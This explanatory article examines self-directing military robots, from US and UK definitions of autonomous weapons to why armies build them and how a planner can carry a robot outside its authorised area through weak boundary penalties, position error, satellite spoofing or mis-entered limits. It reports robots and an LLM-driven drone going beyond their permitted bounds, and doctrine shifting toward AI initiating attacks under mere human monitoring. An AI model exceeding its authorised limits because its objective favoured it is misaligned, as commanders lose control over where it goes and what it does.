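# Self-directing military robots: why they are built to choose their own actions, and what follows when nobody can explain one

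## What is a self-directing military robot?

A self-directing military robot is a machine that receives a goal and a set of limits from people and then chooses its own actions by analysing what its sensors detect. These machines may fly, drive, or travel on or under water. Many are unarmed and only watch, map or haul, while others carry guns or explosives. No person steers them from moment to moment, and no programmer has specified in advance what they will do in every situation. They are usually called "autonomous", but armed forces, manufacturers and lawyers define that word in several ways, and the differences matter once a robot does something its commanders did not expect.

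*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study funded by the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, defines a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. By this definition, the Predator, a drone that a crew on the ground flies by radio, is a robot to the extent that it makes some decisions itself, such as navigation. A child's remote-controlled car is not a robot, because the person holding the handset controls it entirely. Lin, Bekey and Abney set aside the question of whether a machine can really think. Likewise, saying that a robot "chooses" or "decides" means only that its software has compared options and put one into effect.

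### One patrol, three machines

Suppose a navy wants to watch the mouth of a bay overnight and has three small uncrewed boats with the same hull, engine and sensors.

An operator on shore steers the first boat by radio, watching video from its camera. When a fishing vessel anchors across the patrol line, the operator sees it and steers around it. The operator decides the boat's course throughout, so if the radio fails, the boat can only follow whatever fallback routine its makers installed.

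The second boat runs on explicit programming, meaning instructions that state in advance which action follows which condition. Engineers have entered eight points to visit in order and a handful of rules. If the radar shows an obstacle within 200 metres, the boat turns 30 degrees to the right until the way is clear. If fuel drops below a quarter, it goes home. Anyone with the rules and the sensor readings could work out the boat's next move by hand. It will turn right to avoid the fishing vessel every time, even with a sandbank on that side, unless the engineers have included a rule for sandbanks.

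The third boat's goal is to report as many of the vessels entering the bay as possible before dawn, while staying inside the marked area and keeping enough fuel to return. Its planner, the software that compares possible courses of action and picks one, generates many candidate routes and estimates how many vessels the boat would spot and how much fuel it would burn on each. The boat starts along the best-scoring route, and a few seconds later the planner repeats the comparison with new readings. When it meets the anchored fishing vessel, this boat might pass on the left, wait, or leave the patrol line and sit beside a channel buoy because most of the night's traffic has gone that way, even though no line of its program mentions fishing vessels or that buoy.

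British military doctrine once drew nearly the same contrast for aircraft. The Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), also known by its number, Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2, separates three things:

- A remotely piloted aircraft has a pilot, who flies it from somewhere else.
- An automated system follows a predefined set of rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output.
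- An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". From that, and from its perception of its surroundings, it takes "appropriate action" to bring about a desired state, choosing among alternatives with or without a human overseeing it.

The ministry attached a warning to the last of these, that the overall activity of an autonomous aircraft will be predictable but individual actions may not be. The same is true of the third boat. Its commander can be fairly confident that it will spend the night watching the bay, but cannot know where in the bay it will be at three in the morning.

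The word "appropriate" in the British definition causes a problem. If a system is autonomous only when its action is appropriate, the definition excludes a machine that chooses a bad action by the same process it would use to choose a good one. For studying robots that go where they should not, it is better to define self-direction by how a machine chooses its actions and to judge the quality of those actions separately.

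### When is a robot an autonomous weapon system?

None of the three boats is armed. The most widely cited definition for armed machines comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". Selecting a target means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement.

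The department also defines two related terms. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can also select and engage targets unaided, but its design lets an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. It may still perform many tasks by itself, including tracking, ranking the selected targets, timing the shot and homing in.

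The core wording has barely changed since the first edition came out in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted that edition at the time, and the only difference in that sentence is that the older text had "a human operator". Dropping "human" changed little, since the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

These definitions are harder to apply. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets, and semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only targets a person has picked. Because the first definition concerns the machine's abilities and the second concerns its planned use, a single machine can meet both. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis of July 2026, gives the example of the Altius drones from the American company Anduril. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission cycle alone, but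 according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must approve each engagement. The analysis concludes that a weapon's category depends partly on the choice to let it act. It also describes a case the definitions don't settle, in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still engaging what the commander selected.

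The British definition has a different weakness, which is that its phrase about understanding higher-level intent can be read in two ways. On a modest reading, a machine only has to accept a goal and turn it into actions, as planning software already does. On a demanding reading, it must grasp a commander's purpose as a good junior officer would. The ministry evidently had the demanding reading in mind, because the same 2017 publication states that fully autonomous weapon systems did not yet exist and might never exist. *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, by the weapons-law campaign group Article 36, called the definition "narrow and futuristic" and argued that it made Britain's promise not to build such weapons meaningless. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry in April 2023, Watts objected that the definition set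 a very high and possibly unattainable bar and differed from those used by many other states.

The two countries' terms can differ widely, even for the same weapon. The Phalanx gun is a mounted weapon that defends ships against missiles. In its automatic mode, as Watts describes it, it detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. That fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon system, but the British publication called Phalanx "automated".

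Neither definition is entirely settled today. The Ministry of Defence has withdrawn the 2017 publication and replaced it with *UK Air Power* (2022). Watts quotes the newer volume as stating that Britain has no armed autonomous aircraft and does not intend to develop any. The meaning of that statement depends on what counts as autonomous, and the UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, a summary of the Lords committee's findings, records that the country had no operational definition of autonomous weapons. In an April 2024 debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), a member of the Lords complained that the government was still resisting one.

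In the United States, the January 2023 directive replaced the 2012 edition. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the secretary of defense to issue an update within 90 days and to review the directive every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. News coverage has not shown a new edition, but one may exist, so the 2023 wording is best treated as the latest known text.

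### Movement, mission and force

The American definition concerns targets and contains nothing about movement. The directive does not even apply to unarmed platforms, so a scouting vehicle that picked its own route across a desert for a week would lie outside it. A gun bolted to a deck, unable to go anywhere, can lie squarely inside. "Is it autonomous?" is therefore too coarse a question. Lin and colleagues left room for a finer one when they defined a machine's autonomy as operating without external control "at least in some areas of operation". For military robots three such areas are worth keeping apart:

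- **Movement.** The robot works out its own path and speed, and gets around obstacles, on the way to a place that a person has chosen.
- **Conduct of the mission.** The robot works out what to do next in pursuit of the goal: which part of the area to search, whether to follow a contact or let it go, when to turn for home.
- **Use of force.** The robot selects a target and attacks it with no further human decision.

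Military robots commonly steer themselves while people choose their targets. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security, while each drone could adjust its own flight path even after losing its pilot's radio signal. The drones could also identify and prioritise targets with onboard image recognition, so identifying targets was already hard to separate from choosing them.

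The third boat directs its own movement and its own mission. It would still direct both if it were fitted with a machine gun that needed an operator's approval for every shot. The armed boat would be semi-autonomous in American terms, but it could still carry a loaded gun somewhere nobody sent it. Human control over targets guards against the wrong use of force but does not ensure that the robot goes where it should.

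### "It was not programmed to do that"

When a self-directing robot does something unexpected, its makers can often truthfully say that nobody programmed that specific action, even though they designed the robot to choose its own actions.

It may mean that no person wrote an instruction linking that action to that situation. This is true of nearly everything the third boat does, including its successes, such as waiting beside the buoy. Or a listener may take it to mean that the action came from something other than human work, which is false. Engineers wrote the planner and decided what it would count as a gain or a loss. A commander supplied the goal and the limits. Where part of the software learned from examples, as image-recognition software generally does, engineers chose the examples and the training procedure, though the procedure set the software's internal numbers.

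Chess programs are a familiar parallel. Programmers give them the rules of the game, a way to search through possible moves, and a way to score positions or learn to score them. The program uses these to find winning moves that its programmers did not specify and, being weaker players, often could not have found themselves.

Official descriptions can blur the same two meanings. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, says there is no agreed definition of autonomy. It cites one from Dstl, the government's defence laboratory, which refers to a system using AI to determine its own course of action. POST adds that autonomous systems can respond to situations "that were not pre-programmed". In such cases, the programmers still built the system's means of responding to a situation they did not foresee.

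Lin and colleagues dispute the belief that robots do only what their programmers have told them to do, and they list "emergent, unexpected behavior" alongside malfunction among the risks of armed robots. The belief is true in the thin sense that every output of the machine follows from its code, data and sensor readings, but this doesn't help a commander predict the output. People usually mean that somebody foresaw the action and wrote it down, which is false for the third boat. It can also be false for the second, once its rules are numerous enough to combine in ways its programmers never checked. The British distinction between predictable automated systems and less predictable autonomous ones is therefore a matter of degree.

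A robot can also behave unexpectedly when nothing is broken. Under the Department of Defense's definition, a weapon system fails when it cannot perform "as intended or designed", and the listed causes include unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A planner may work exactly as its engineers designed it and still send the boat somewhere no commander intended.

### The authorised area

A robot's authorised area is the ground, water or airspace in which commanders permit it to operate, often for a stated period.

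The arrangements are clearest in the air, and the 2017 British publication describes them as they stood then. A pilot on board can see and avoid other aircraft, but a pilot on the ground cannot once the drone is out of sight, and none of Britain's drones at that time carried equipment that could do it instead. The drone therefore had to stay within sight of its operator, in Britain generally within 500 metres horizontally and 400 feet vertically, or fly in segregated airspace, a block set aside for uncrewed aircraft with strict control over entry. In operations in military-controlled airspace, the air component commander, who directs the operation's air forces, set the airspace's structure and rules, and staff published them in an airspace control order and special instructions. Commanders also set the limits on land and at sea, though the officer responsible and the form of the order vary.

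An authorised area is first set out in an order, which binds people. For a self-directing robot, someone must also turn the order into data, typically a set of coordinates and times that the software can compare with the robot's estimate of its own position. If the data and the order differ, the order defines the authorised area. This can happen when an operator mistypes a coordinate, or when a commander shrinks the area after the robot has left and the change never reaches it.

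A departure is any movement of the robot out of its authorised area that no human ordered. The cause may be a jammed rudder, a false satellite fix or a route that the planner picked, and an observer watching the boat cross the line could not tell which. If the operator of the first boat steers it across the same line, the operator has disobeyed an order, and the crossing does not count as a departure.

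## Why build a military robot that chooses its own actions?

The usual reason for sending a robot instead of soldiers is that no one on board dies if the enemy destroys it. When people are sent, they may also need rescuing. CSIS gives the example of an American F-15E that went down over Iran in April 2026. Bringing home its crew of two took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. Akim, a Ukrainian soldier quoted by UNIAN, runs ground-robot missions from a basement less than 10 kilometres from the front, and says that every job a machine does is one that a comrade doesn't have to do. But his vehicles are remotely driven, and they keep soldiers out of danger as well as self-directing ones would. Saving lives is therefore a reason to build robots, but not by itself a reason to let them choose their own actions.

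Ukraine's army has made wide use of ground robots without taking that further step. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* reports that ground robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. In October they carried out 31,398, according to a ministry statement carried in Infobae's *Los drones terrestres ucranianos cumplieron en octubre 31.398 misiones en la guerra* (2026). Units earn points for these missions and exchange them for more drones and electronic-warfare equipment. This gives them a reason to log every trip, so some of the rise may reflect more complete records. However, specialists from Brave1, Ukraine's defence-innovation platform, verify the missions, as UA.News reported in *For the first time, the Defense Forces' ground units carried out more*.

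Most of these vehicles have a human driver who controls them by radio, according to David Roberts, head of the British arm of the manufacturer ARX Robotics, in *Robot Tempur Otonom Dikembangkan, Medan Perang Hadirkan Tantangan* (2026). The Indonesian newspaper article draws on Business Insider's interviews with robot makers. The vehicles also move slowly over open ground, a unit may lose three or four in a week, and wounded soldiers don't always agree to ride on one. Ground robots carry out at most 0.3 per cent of Ukraine's medical evacuations, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot*.

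The case for self-direction therefore has to rest on something that remote driving and explicit programming cannot provide.

### Situations nobody can list in advance

A designer who relies on explicit programming must foresee each condition that calls for a different action. Suppose a robot's sensors report only 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the ground ahead is wet or whether something is moving on the left. Those facts can combine in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) ways. Engineers write a few hundred general rules rather than one for each combination, and eventually two rules conflict or a situation arises that none of them covers.

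Lanes, markings and traffic laws make the problem easier for self-driving cars on roads. Roberts points out that a battlefield has none of these, and that a person may be hiding in the grass. Mike McGinty, who runs the British robot maker Digital Concepts Engineering, gives the example of a line on the ground, which might be a hole, a log, a burn mark, a shadow, a crocodile or a human being.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called RACER to deal with such terrain. At the launch, the programme's manager, Stuart Young, said he wanted software that would pick out features in the sensor data, make "on-the-spot driving decisions" and adjust its own settings as it drove (DARPA, 2020). According to Inside GNSS's *DARPA’s RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS*, RACER's designers assume satellite navigation will be unreliable or missing, and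 rely less on preprogrammed paths.

On 15 October 2026 DARPA tried four of these vehicles as a team at Fort Knox, Kentucky. OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which relays the US Army's account, describes the sequence:

1. Satellite images supplied a simulated warning of a threat, and an operator assigned the mission to the team. To set a route, an operator marks a grid over a passable corridor, and the vehicles then read the ground with their own sensors.
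2. One vehicle went ahead along a track while three waited. Halfway up a hill it detected a possible target and stopped for orders.
3. Two more vehicles moved up to cover it.
4. A simulated rocket, which a human operator had to approve, hit a target about 275 metres away.

*Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) uses "hunt" for robots that searched for and detected targets but did not decide whether to shoot. "All the mobility, all the movement, all the detections, all of that is autonomous," said Jason Gregory, DARPA's technical adviser, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. A person received a cropped picture of each detection and decided what to do about it. The trial was a demonstration for about two dozen visitors, with no real enemy trying to hide or shoot back. DARPA planned another for December,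 with serving soldiers.

The vehicles at Fort Knox climbed the hill even though nobody could have written a rule for each rut on it. For movement, this supports the argument that robots should choose their own actions because designers cannot list every situation in advance. But the vehicles had little freedom. People chose the mission and marked the corridor, and the lead robot responded to a possible enemy by stopping and waiting, which a single written rule could make it do.

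The argument also creates a problem for the people who make it, because if designers cannot list the situations a robot will meet, they cannot test it in all of them. They can test a large sample and hope the rest are similar, but an enemy has good reason to create the situations they left out. A good planner does not help when the recognition software mistakes the human being in McGinty's example for a log, because the planner will then compare routes that run over the person.

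### When the link fails

CSIS calls the radio link to the operator the one weakness that today's drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats share. Jamming, a hill or the curve of the Earth can cut it, and most of these machines then crash or drift off course. A robot that can choose its own next move could carry on. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, considers the ability to work under heavy electronic warfare the key to the technical contest with Russia. But he told the Associated Press, according to UNIAN, that his aim is effectiveness, not complete autonomy.

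Simpler methods can provide much of this. A fallback routine can tell a robot to stop, retrace its path or follow a list of stored coordinates. Roberts says that robots in Ukraine already follow stored coordinates when they lose contact with their operator. Brave1 is offering money for supply robots that can return to base unaided. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, although the cable limits range and can break.

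Fallback routines work badly when neither stopping nor returning to base is acceptable. A robot carrying a wounded man cannot safely wait in the open for the jamming to end, and if shellfire has blocked its stored route, it must find another. Letting the robot choose its own actions is a real advantage in that case.

The argument becomes much more contentious when the robot is armed. At Fort Knox, a person had to receive a picture and send back approval before anything could fire. An enemy can disarm such a robot by jamming the communication link. Its commander can accept this or let the robot fire without approval whenever the link is down, which would make it an autonomous weapon system at the times when no one is watching. An operator who has lost contact also cannot see that the robot has left its authorised area or call it back.

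### One soldier, several machines

An uncrewed vehicle still needs people to run it. CSIS counts three to six people for a single strike by a first-person-view drone, a small drone steered by a pilot watching through its camera. They include a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who approves the attack. An army short of soldiers would like each person to run several drones instead.

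The Lava regiment of Ukraine's National Guard has made the best-documented attempt. In late October 2026 its parent corps, Khartiia, announced a supply run on the Kharkiv front, which it called the first mission of its kind in combat. Interfax-Ukraine's *"Лава" вперше в історії провела успішну місію НРК під керуванням штучного інтелекту* gives the corps's description. First, a special ground robot drove the route and used lidar, a laser rangefinder, to build a three-dimensional model of the surroundings. The cargo robot then followed the model. It used cameras to detect the road, the verge and any obstacles, and its software decided how to drive. The operator could correct its path or set its speed for a section of the route.

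According to the corps, the robot drove 93 per cent of a 20-kilometre route and the operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres, though some news reports said the robot covered nearly 20 kilometres with no human intervention. People had chosen the route and a machine had already scanned it. Lava dealt with unlisted situations largely through this preparation, which reduced their number.

Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-robot battalion, said that the operator stops being a driver and becomes a dispatcher, and that the goal is one dispatcher for several robots. Some arithmetic shows what that might involve. Suppose each robot needs its dispatcher 7 per cent of the time, matching the share of the distance in the Lava run, and that the robots get into difficulty independently of one another. The chance that two or more of *n* robots need help at the same moment is

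1 − 0.93ⁿ − *n* × 0.07 × 0.93ⁿ⁻¹

which comes to about 4 per cent for five robots and 15 per cent for ten. One person could manage five on those terms, at least on a quiet day.

The assumption that robots get into trouble independently of one another is doubtful, because one jammer or one ambush can stop every robot on a road at once. That is when the dispatcher has the most to do. Watching also takes effort, even when nothing needs correcting. Lava used one operator and two robots, counting the one that scanned the road, to make one delivery. At Fort Knox a room of operators watched four vehicles. Overland AI, whose vehicles took part there, advertises that one operator can position several of them while the enemy is jamming, but this is a sales claim, and neither the Lava run nor the Fort Knox trial showed that fewer people were needed. The Lava run did reduce the operator's driving. The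 corps says that steering a ground robot takes hours of concentration and that one mistake can end the mission, so less driving is useful in itself.

### Threats that outrun people

An attack drone flying at 30 metres a second arrives ten seconds after it comes into view 300 metres away. In that time a remote operator has to notice it, recognise it, aim and fire. The operator may manage this for one drone, but probably not for five coming from different directions.

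In August 2026, drones attacked a driverless pickup truck that was clearing mines during an exercise at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. The truck steered itself through the area while its automated turret destroyed the drones, according to Military Times' *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions* (2026). It is unclear from the word "automated" whether a soldier approved the shots. Part of the account comes from Forterra, which fitted out the truck.

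Speed is a good reason to automate reactions, but engineers can often program fast reactions explicitly. A turret defending a truck has few options to compare, so it can follow a simple rule, such as shooting anything small that flies straight at the truck. The Phalanx gun defends ships in a similar way. Choosing the truck's route for the next three hours is less urgent, so the need to respond to a ten-second threat doesn't explain why the truck should choose that route itself.

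American planners apply the speed argument far more widely. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not announce, a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official procedure US forces use to decide what to attack. Bloomberg News obtained the text, and NDTV republished its report. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, and it predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the armed forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of future warfare and the progress of America's adversaries.

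A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The official's statement and the doctrine can both be true, since the official was describing the present and the doctrine's chapter concerns the future. But the official's assurance does not limit what the department may do later.

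If a human only monitors an attack instead of initiating it, the attack goes ahead unless that person steps in. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from speed, because if events move too fast for people to make the decision, they will usually move too fast for people to stop the attack. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas", but it leaves the ethical guidelines to be written elsewhere.

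The Pentagon is also building an organisation for such machines, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027. A new command of this rank needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. Despite the command's name, most of its stated mission is to produce cheap unmanned systems in quantity and bring scattered drone projects under one headquarters, and remotely driven machines would serve that mission too.

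### Command by intent

Officers already direct people they cannot see or reach, using a method many Western armies call mission command. A superior states what a subordinate is to achieve and why, and sets limits. The subordinate chooses the method, because plans will go wrong and the radio may fail. A captain with orders to keep the enemy off a bridge until noon might defend the bridge, block the road leading to it, or attack first.

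Those are also reasons for building self-directing robots, so supporters can present such robots as an extension of normal military practice. The British definition of an autonomous system encourages this comparison by referring to higher-level intent. Such autonomy is still mostly an aspiration. Robot makers speak of "mission-level autonomy", in which a commander gives a vehicle its objective and the machine decides every movement. Roberts expects this within one or two years and says no company has yet deployed it in operations. CSIS similarly found in 2026 that nobody had fielded a drone able to do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and that Russia's V2U had come closest. Later in the same paper, however, CSIS writes that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, which is inconsistent with that finding.

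The comparison is weakest where it assumes that the subordinate has background knowledge. The captain knows things the order leaves out, including that the bridge is not worth a massacre and that the far bank belongs to a neutral country. A planner has only what people or training have put into it. If nobody entered the border, the planner will choose a route without accounting for it.

Before setting out, the captain can also ask what to do if refugees are on the bridge, and her superior may then realise that the order was a bad one. A robot raises a query only if engineers have foreseen the need for it and the communications link is working. Afterwards, the superior can ask the captain why she acted as she did, compare her answer with other people's, and reprimand her, remove her from command or send her for trial. Knowing this affects how she behaves when nobody is watching. Engineers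 can alter a robot or withdraw it from service, but that prospect doesn't affect its choices during a mission.

Defenders of the robots can fairly reply that human subordinates have flaws too. They misunderstand orders, panic and sometimes lie about their reasons, and they get tired, which Akim says his machines do not. When engineers find a fault in a robot's software, they can correct every copy much faster than an army can retrain all its captains. But until someone finds the fault, every copy has it, while a hundred captains will seldom all make the same mistake at once.

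### Why commanders want predictable forces

A commander also has to coordinate the robot with other units. Artillery crews need to know where they must not fire, and patrols need to know whether a machine they see is their own side's. Suppose a robot that can travel at 10 kilometres an hour in any direction has been out of contact for half an hour. It could be anywhere within 5 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 79 square kilometres. Officers must keep their fire out of that area or risk hitting the robot and anyone near it.

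Commanders also have a personal reason to care, because the April doctrine makes them responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use. That gives them good reason to prefer a simpler machine whose movements they can predict. Some in the industry also doubt the technology's reliability. Anthropic, which supplies AI tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the department after insisting that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

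A commander needs confidence that a robot's unexpected choices will stay within known bounds. She doesn't need to foresee every turn it makes, just as she doesn't foresee every step her captains take. The marked corridor at Fort Knox and the scanned road near Kharkiv help by setting such bounds. If the robot that has been silent for half an hour is confined to a corridor 200 metres wide, it must be somewhere in a strip of about two square kilometres, even if it could have gone in either direction. That estimate holds only as long as the robot stays in the corridor.

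## How can it leave its authorised area without being programmed to?

A self-directing robot can leave its authorised area even when nothing is broken and it has no instruction to leave. Its planner may score a route that crosses the boundary higher than any route inside it. The software may also have the wrong position for the robot or the boundary, so the robot can be outside the area while its own map shows it inside.

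### The decision loop

The planner's comparison of routes is one part of a longer loop, which the software of a typical self-directing robot repeats, often several times a second:

1. Sensors such as cameras, radar, a compass and a satellite receiver take readings.
2. The software combines the readings into an estimate of where the robot is, how fast it is moving and what is around it.
3. The planner generates possible plans, perhaps a few dozen routes or many thousands.
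4. The planner scores each plan with its objective function, a formula that engineers have written for the purpose.
5. The robot starts on the plan with the highest score.
6. New readings arrive and the loop begins again, so the robot usually carries out only the opening of a plan before a newer one replaces it.

The rule for choosing is "take the plan with the highest expected score". As a formula:

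a* = arg max over *a* in *A* of [ Σₒ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*) − C(*a*) ]

*A* is the set of plans, and *a* is one of them. Each *o* is a possible outcome of that plan, P(*o* | *a*) is the estimated probability of that outcome if the robot follows the plan, and V(*o*) is the value people have assigned to it. C(*a*) measures the fuel, time or risk the plan involves. "Arg max" means the plan that makes the whole bracket largest.

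The formula has no term for permission, so a boundary affects the choice only if engineers build it in. They can make the boundary soft by adding a penalty for crossing it to the cost C(*a*), or hard by removing from the set *A* every plan that crosses it.

Some robots act without this explicit comparison, using a learned policy instead. This is a program, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings directly into actions. Engineers let it practise, mostly in simulation, while a training procedure adjusts the network's numbers to make actions that lead to high reward more likely. The reward serves as the objective function, but only during training. In the field, the network may not compute a score, and it will stay within a boundary only if it learned to do so in training.

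A language-model planner reads a text description of its situation and writes out the steps to take. *PEACE* (2026), a design for drones that use such a planner, sends the model two messages each time it plans. The first stays the same and lists the available commands, the mission rules and the answer format. The software updates the second each time with the task, the drone's current state, a description of its surroundings and a short history. The model's reply may match what a scoring formula would have picked, but it doesn't include a score showing why one route beat another.

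### A boundary with a price

Suppose an unarmed ground robot has the job of keeping a suspect vehicle in view, and the vehicle drives across the boundary of the robot's authorised area. Engineers have set the value of keeping the vehicle in view at 100 and the penalty for crossing the boundary at 50. All figures in this example are illustrative.

| Plan | Chance of keeping the vehicle in view | Expected value | Running cost | Boundary penalty | Score |
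|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay inside and watch from a distance | 0.2 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Cross and follow | 0.9 | 90 | 5 | 50 | 35 |

The robot crosses because 35 is more than 18. Its program contains the boundary, and the planner took it into account, but the engineers had set the penalty for crossing lower than the gain from crossing.

Without a penalty, the crossing plan would score 85. It loses to the inside plan only if the penalty takes away more than 85 − 18, so any penalty above 67 keeps the robot inside. More generally, the penalty must exceed

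(p_out − p_in) × V − (c_out − c_in)

where V is the value of success, p_out and p_in are the chances of success outside and inside, and c_out and c_in are the running costs.

Nearly everything in that expression can change during a mission. An engineer who calculates the threshold in the workshop might set the penalty at 70 and assume the robot will stay inside. If a commander later raises the vehicle's value from 100 to 110, the threshold rises to 74 and the robot crosses. It also crosses if dust reduces the chance of success inside from 0.2 to 0.1, which raises the threshold to 77. Nobody has changed the boundary setting in either case. An enemy who understands the arrangement could draw the robot out by driving something valuable just beyond the line.

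The penalty's effect also depends on how the software applies it. If the software deducts 50 once, when the robot crosses the boundary, the robot has no further reason to hurry back, because the deduction is the same whether it stays out or returns. If the software applies a penalty for every second outside, the total for cutting a corner for two seconds may be almost nothing.

With a hard boundary, the planner deletes "cross and follow" before scoring any plans. The robot then takes the inside plan, which scores 18, even if the vehicle's value is raised to a million.

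Engineers still have reasons to use soft boundaries. Sometimes every available plan crosses the line, as when a strong current is carrying a boat with a weak engine out of its area. A planner with a hard boundary then has no plan to choose, so its makers must have decided beforehand what it should do. If they chose "stop the engine", the boat drifts out anyway. A planner with a soft boundary can look for the shortest excursion.

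A hard boundary can also take effect too late. A boat moving at 10 metres a second that slows by half a metre per second every second needs 100 metres to stop. If its planner plans only five seconds ahead, the boundary first appears in its plans when the boat is about 50 metres away. Unless the boat can turn in the remaining space, it will cross the boundary, even though the planner never accepted a plan that did so. Engineers can prevent this by making the planner plan further ahead or accept only plans that leave room to stop.

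### When the position is wrong

The planner compares the boundary with the robot's estimated position, which always contains some error. For a boat running alongside the line, let the error towards or away from the line follow a normal, bell-shaped curve with a standard error of 10 metres. The planner aims to keep 5 metres inside. The boat is really outside whenever the error towards the line exceeds 5 metres, which is half a standard error. The chance of that is

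1 − Φ(5 / 10) ≈ 0.31

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z standard errors. At any given moment, then, the boat has about a 31 per cent chance of being outside while its own map shows it inside. Reducing the risk to 1 in 1,000 takes a margin of 3.09 standard errors, or about 31 metres.

Those figures are for a single moment. If the boat's position error takes 100 independent values over a patrol, a risk of 1 in 1,000 each time gives a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or nearly 10 per cent, of crossing the boundary at least once. Keeping the risk for the whole patrol to 1 in 1,000 requires a wider margin of about 43 metres. A corridor 200 metres wide would then lose 86 metres of its width, and a commander who needs the room may prefer to accept more risk.

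Uncertainty about position also weakens a soft boundary. A planner that accounts for this multiplies the penalty by the probability that the robot is outside. On the track 5 metres inside the line, a penalty of 50 becomes an expected 0.31 × 50, or about 15, which a modest gain can outweigh.

When satellite signals disappear, a robot can estimate its position from its speed and heading, but small errors build up. A one-degree compass error puts a vehicle about 175 metres off course after 10 kilometres.

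False satellite signals are worse because the error no longer follows the bell curve. An enemy transmits an imitation of the real signals, and the receiver calculates a position that can be wrong by any distance the enemy chooses. If the reported position is 300 metres west of the true one, a boat that steers to stay 100 metres inside its eastern boundary will be 200 metres beyond it. A hard boundary doesn't help, because the planner checks it against the false position. The robot can detect the trick only by comparing the satellite position with other information, such as its compass and speed, its depth sounder or landmarks on its cameras.

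### A boundary the planner never received

A mistyped coordinate is only one way the planner's data can differ from the order. Someone may leave out the boundary, load yesterday's mission file, or enter "500" for a radius in metres when the software reads the field as kilometres. A planner with no boundary, or with one hundreds of kilometres away, will treat forbidden ground like any other.

In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) report a mistake of this type in the battery limits of their own drone software. They had written the limits as fractions, 0.25 for a low battery and 0.10 for a critical one. One autopilot reported a battery at 77 per cent as 77.0 instead of 0.77, so the reading would never have fallen to either limit in time to trigger a response. The limits would have looked correct to anyone reading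 the program. Ramos Silva and Burke fixed the fault by converting the readings to a common scale.

A wrong boundary can also trap a robot. In one simulated flight, a language model looked up a hospital, flew a drone there, drew a new fence around the hospital and switched it on. The fence then blocked every command that would have brought the drone home.

A language-model planner might also infer a limit that nobody has stated. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* with 12,279 tasks, mostly for robots working around people. Each task describes a goal and a situation without listing which actions are dangerous. For example, a robot might have to put down a knife while a child is nearby, and it could do so by leaving the knife on the table or shutting it in a drawer. A program then checks each plan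 against danger conditions that the model never saw, so the verdict doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the model's wording.

Of 23 models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best at planning. On the harder set of 1,044 tasks it failed to produce a workable plan only 0.4 per cent of the time, yet on more than 28 per cent of tasks its plan was dangerous. The results of all 23 fit a simple product closely:

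S ≈ F × I

Among the 18 open-source models, the share of tasks completed, safely or not, ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 per cent and rose steeply with model size. The share in which the model avoided the danger, whether or not its plan would have worked, stayed between 38 and 57 per cent. The larger models therefore completed more tasks safely mainly because they completed more tasks. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting did best, avoiding the danger in 81 per cent of tasks, and newer models may do better still.

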